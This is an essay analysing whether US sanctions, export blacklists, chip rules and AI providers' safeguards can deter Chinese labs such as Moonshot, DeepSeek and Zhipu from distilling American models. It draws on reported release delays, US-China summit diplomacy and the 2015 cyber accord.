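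Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says distillation offers the labs a high expected benefit at "near-zero expected cost". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tried to change that on 21 July 2026 by threatening sanctions on Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. More than four months later, no sanctions on that ground appear to have followed.

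A lab might also doubt the threat because some Americans oppose carrying it out. Fedasiuk describes a group of software engineers and technologists who rely on Chinese models and warn against restricting them. They could object to sanctions that made a popular free model harder to use, even if they disapproved of how the lab had trained it.

### What the labs did after the accusations

MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which shows how much a lab may value answers from the newest model. But the switch is weak evidence about whether labs can be deterred, because nobody had yet publicly accused MiniMax or threatened it with a penalty.

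The months after the February disclosure are a better test. Anthropic had publicly named Moonshot and DeepSeek, yet it traced much larger campaigns to both that summer, so publicity alone didn't stop either lab. It may have made them more careful or slowed the growth of their campaigns, but Anthropic's totals can't show whether it did.

Those totals end in July, so they offer little evidence about the effect of Bessent's threat. The later evidence is less detailed. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described reports that both labs had trained newer models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

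The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cites people with direct knowledge who say Chinese developers are rushing to extract from the latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI have become harder targets. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed the company's work and that Google's and Meta's newest releases were attractive substitutes. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

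If these accounts are right, denial is working at individual companies but not yet across the industry. Moonshot wouldn't look for substitutes if it could still get everything it wanted from Claude. It seems to have been looking for an easier target rather than trying to avoid punishment, since the same government would impose the penalty whether it extracted from Google's models or Anthropic's.

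Any single provider can achieve only so much by restricting access. If Claude, GPT and Gemini are about equally good at coding, a lab needs only one of them and can extract from whichever company has the weakest defences. Anthropic's customers could face stricter checks and broken software while a lab collected much the same training data from a competitor.

### Zhipu since its blacklisting

Zhipu (Z.AI), which has been on the Entity List since January 2025, is the closest thing to a natural experiment. It said at the time that the listing would not substantially affect its business.

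Zhipu has released models at a steady pace since then. GLM-4.5 came out in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026, a month after the company went public in Hong Kong. GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and that Zhipu claims a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. A lab crippled by the blacklisting could hardly have kept up this release schedule.

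The listing did not keep Zhipu away from American models either, since the campaign that Anthropic traced to the company began about a year and a half later.

An Entity List entry could still deter extraction in other cases. BIS listed Zhipu over alleged military work, so Zhipu had no reason to think that not extracting from Claude would get it off the list. A second listing would also do it very little harm. The listing may even have made extraction more attractive, since a lab that struggles to buy chips has more reason to use answers generated on someone else's. An unlisted lab that could lose foreign suppliers might react quite differently to a warning.

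Zhipu's record is better evidence about how much damage a listing does. A listed company can buy through intermediaries, rent computing power abroad or set up new businesses. Just Security notes that the risk-intelligence firm Kharon has documented listed Chinese technology companies creating unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The listing may also have done damage that outsiders can't see, since nobody outside Zhipu knows how good its models would have been with easy access to American hardware.

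### The delays Reuters reported

Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, is late. Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that the company had planned to release it that month, and that Moonshot expected much longer gaps between its major models if it lost access to computing power abroad. The article combines the effects of two measures, and some of those effects haven't happened yet.

| Reported effect | Cause given | Has it happened? | Source |
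|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November target | Partly safeguards against extraction | Yes | Two people for the delay, one of them for the cause |
| GLM-5.5 slips from the end of the year to early 2027 or later | New chip rule | No, a forecast | One person |
| Safeguards slowed Moonshot's work | Safeguards against extraction | Yes | One person familiar with Moonshot |
| Moonshot's major releases come a year or more apart, up from six months | Complete loss of computing power abroad | No, a worst case | People familiar with the matter |

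The chip rule can't explain much of the missed November target, because it took effect only on 19 November. Safeguards are a more plausible cause, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been tightening theirs for months, but the source called them only part of the reason. Another possible cause is the size of GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4. Developers often underestimate how long such a jump will take.

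Moonshot's longer gap between releases depends almost entirely on chips. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so K4 would come out in January 2027 after its usual six-month gap, or in July after a year. The July date fits Reuters' estimate of around the middle of 2027. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3, which would explain why Moonshot is so exposed to limits on chip access.

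However, Moonshot can still rent capacity below the rule's threshold. Constantin adds that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent capacity in Europe. The rule applies there too, but European operators that don't need more American chips have less to fear from BIS.

If both forecasts are right, the chip rule will delay these labs by months, while safeguards have so far contributed to a delay of several weeks at Zhipu and an unspecified slowdown at Moonshot. That would support Lambert's view that restricting chips does more than restricting answers. It would also be evidence of denial rather than deterrence, because a lack of answers or computing power has delayed both labs, but neither has decided to stop.

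All of these details come from insiders, as KIberblick points out, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters. People close to a late project may prefer to blame Washington rather than their own engineers, but they may also play the problem down to avoid upsetting investors. If GLM-5.5 comes out in January and performs as well as its American competitors, the safeguards probably did little to hold Zhipu back.

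### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

American officials have also asked China to restrain the labs. In July 2026, Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the extraction could amount to theft of intellectual property, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. AsiaOne reported that, according to a US official, the Chinese officials were open to acting against conduct that was theft but made no concrete commitments.

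The Chinese offer would be hard to use. American law is unclear on whether a model's ordinary answers are anyone's intellectual property, so Beijing could accept the principle and reject nearly every example. Washington might do better to ask for action against false identities and the resellers that supply them, which Chinese officials could agree to without admitting that their companies' models are copies. Fedasiuk makes the same distinction for sanctions. He would punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation, which he says every AI lab uses.

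After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry again rejected the accusations but said it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" about AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The two presidents had already agreed to an official dialogue. They launched it when Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents.

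Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Neither summit appears to have produced a commitment on model extraction.

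The US government has a trade reason not to list DeepSeek or Alibaba's parent company, because doing so could put some of China's recent concessions at risk. In the deal that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in 2025, China promised to effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In May 2026 China agreed to buy American farm goods and Boeing jets, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

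The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. Ng reports that Trump planned to ask Xi in Shenzhen to "do more for our farmers", and the two leaders also expected to meet in Miami in December. Another meeting or deadline is nearly always ahead, which gives officials a reason to wait for a better moment to list a famous Chinese company.

Washington has still taken some action during the truce. It announced the chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Four days after the meeting, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. In the rule, BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips but did not say that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

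One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS was therefore willing to list a small Alibaba-linked company over chips even in the same month as a summit. A lab could reasonably conclude that smuggling chips is riskier than extracting answers from a model.

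### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

The United States has persuaded China to promise restraint once before, in an agreement that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets that would help its own companies compete. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

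In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions over cyberattacks, and that August the press reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington within weeks, so Beijing had good reason to take the threat of sanctions seriously.

Studies of what happened next are mixed. In *Red Line Drawn*, the security firm FireEye (2016) examined 72 groups it believed were based in China and found that their successful intrusions had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. It also found that the remaining attacks were more focused and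 still successful.

Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the accord, starting the next day. By November 2018 the US Trade Representative had concluded that China was still supporting commercial theft by hacking. That office was then justifying tariffs on China, but Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said much the same that month. The accord seems to have helped keep the number of attacks down for a year or two without ending them.

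A similar promise about extraction would be harder to obtain. In 2015, Chinese officials denied hacking companies for commercial gain but were willing to say it was wrong. Today they defend distillation as normal. Many of the earlier hackers also worked for the army, which Xi could order to stop, while most of the accused labs are private companies. He could still put heavy pressure on them, since Chinese regulators have much power over technology companies.

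American AI companies would have an advantage in checking such a promise, because extraction passes through their own systems and they could see whether the traffic fell. But they could easily mistake better concealment for restraint. FireEye counted only the intrusions it could detect, and a lab that switched from using its own accounts to buying transcripts from data vendors would likewise seem to have stopped extracting.

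Just Security would use penalties to obtain a commitment of this kind. It recommends listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first, then sanctioning individual executives, engineers and reseller operators, and freezing the labs' own property only if they continue. A lab could reduce the pressure by verifiably ending its campaigns and dismantling its account networks. Offering this way out is sensible because a lab has no reason to change if the penalty can't end. Sanctions on individuals could also affect staff at labs with no American assets, since an engineer may want to study, work or hold a bank account abroad.

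### Retaliation and self-reliance

In July, after Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures again in September.

Its response to another American blacklist shows what these might look like. On 22 June 2026, after Washington expanded its list of alleged Chinese military companies, China banned exports of goods with both civil and military uses to ten American companies. The ban also covers people in other countries who pass on such goods made in China, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Most of the ten are defence or drone businesses, but MP Materials and USA Rare Earth are trying to build an American supply of the minerals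 that China dominates.

The June measures were limited, and the two presidents still met in September. Retaliation for listing a leading AI lab could be more severe. According to Just Security, China would gain little by punishing American AI companies because they already have limited access to its market. Restricting critical minerals would hurt much more, because the United States has almost no domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

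In effect, China is using deterrence against the United States. If the White House expects China to respond to a listing by cutting off American manufacturers' rare earths, it is less likely to list anyone, and the labs see a lower chance of a penalty. This can protect a lab even if no official has ever approved its extraction or given it money. State backing may therefore help labs more through diplomacy than through subsidies.

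Penalties also give the labs a reason to depend less on the United States. Zhipu has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The labs could also rely more on their own research. Fedasiuk attributes DeepSeek's efficiency breakthrough with R1 mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot with developing its own methods for running large groups of AI agents. He expects that stopping extraction would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

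American pressure is only one reason for the shift to Chinese chips. Beijing has promoted them for years and would probably continue even if Washington lifted every restriction. But each lab that switches has less to lose from the next penalty and becomes more like the domestic lab that no listing could deter. The shift will take time. Moonshot is still looking for computing power in Europe, which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet a full replacement.
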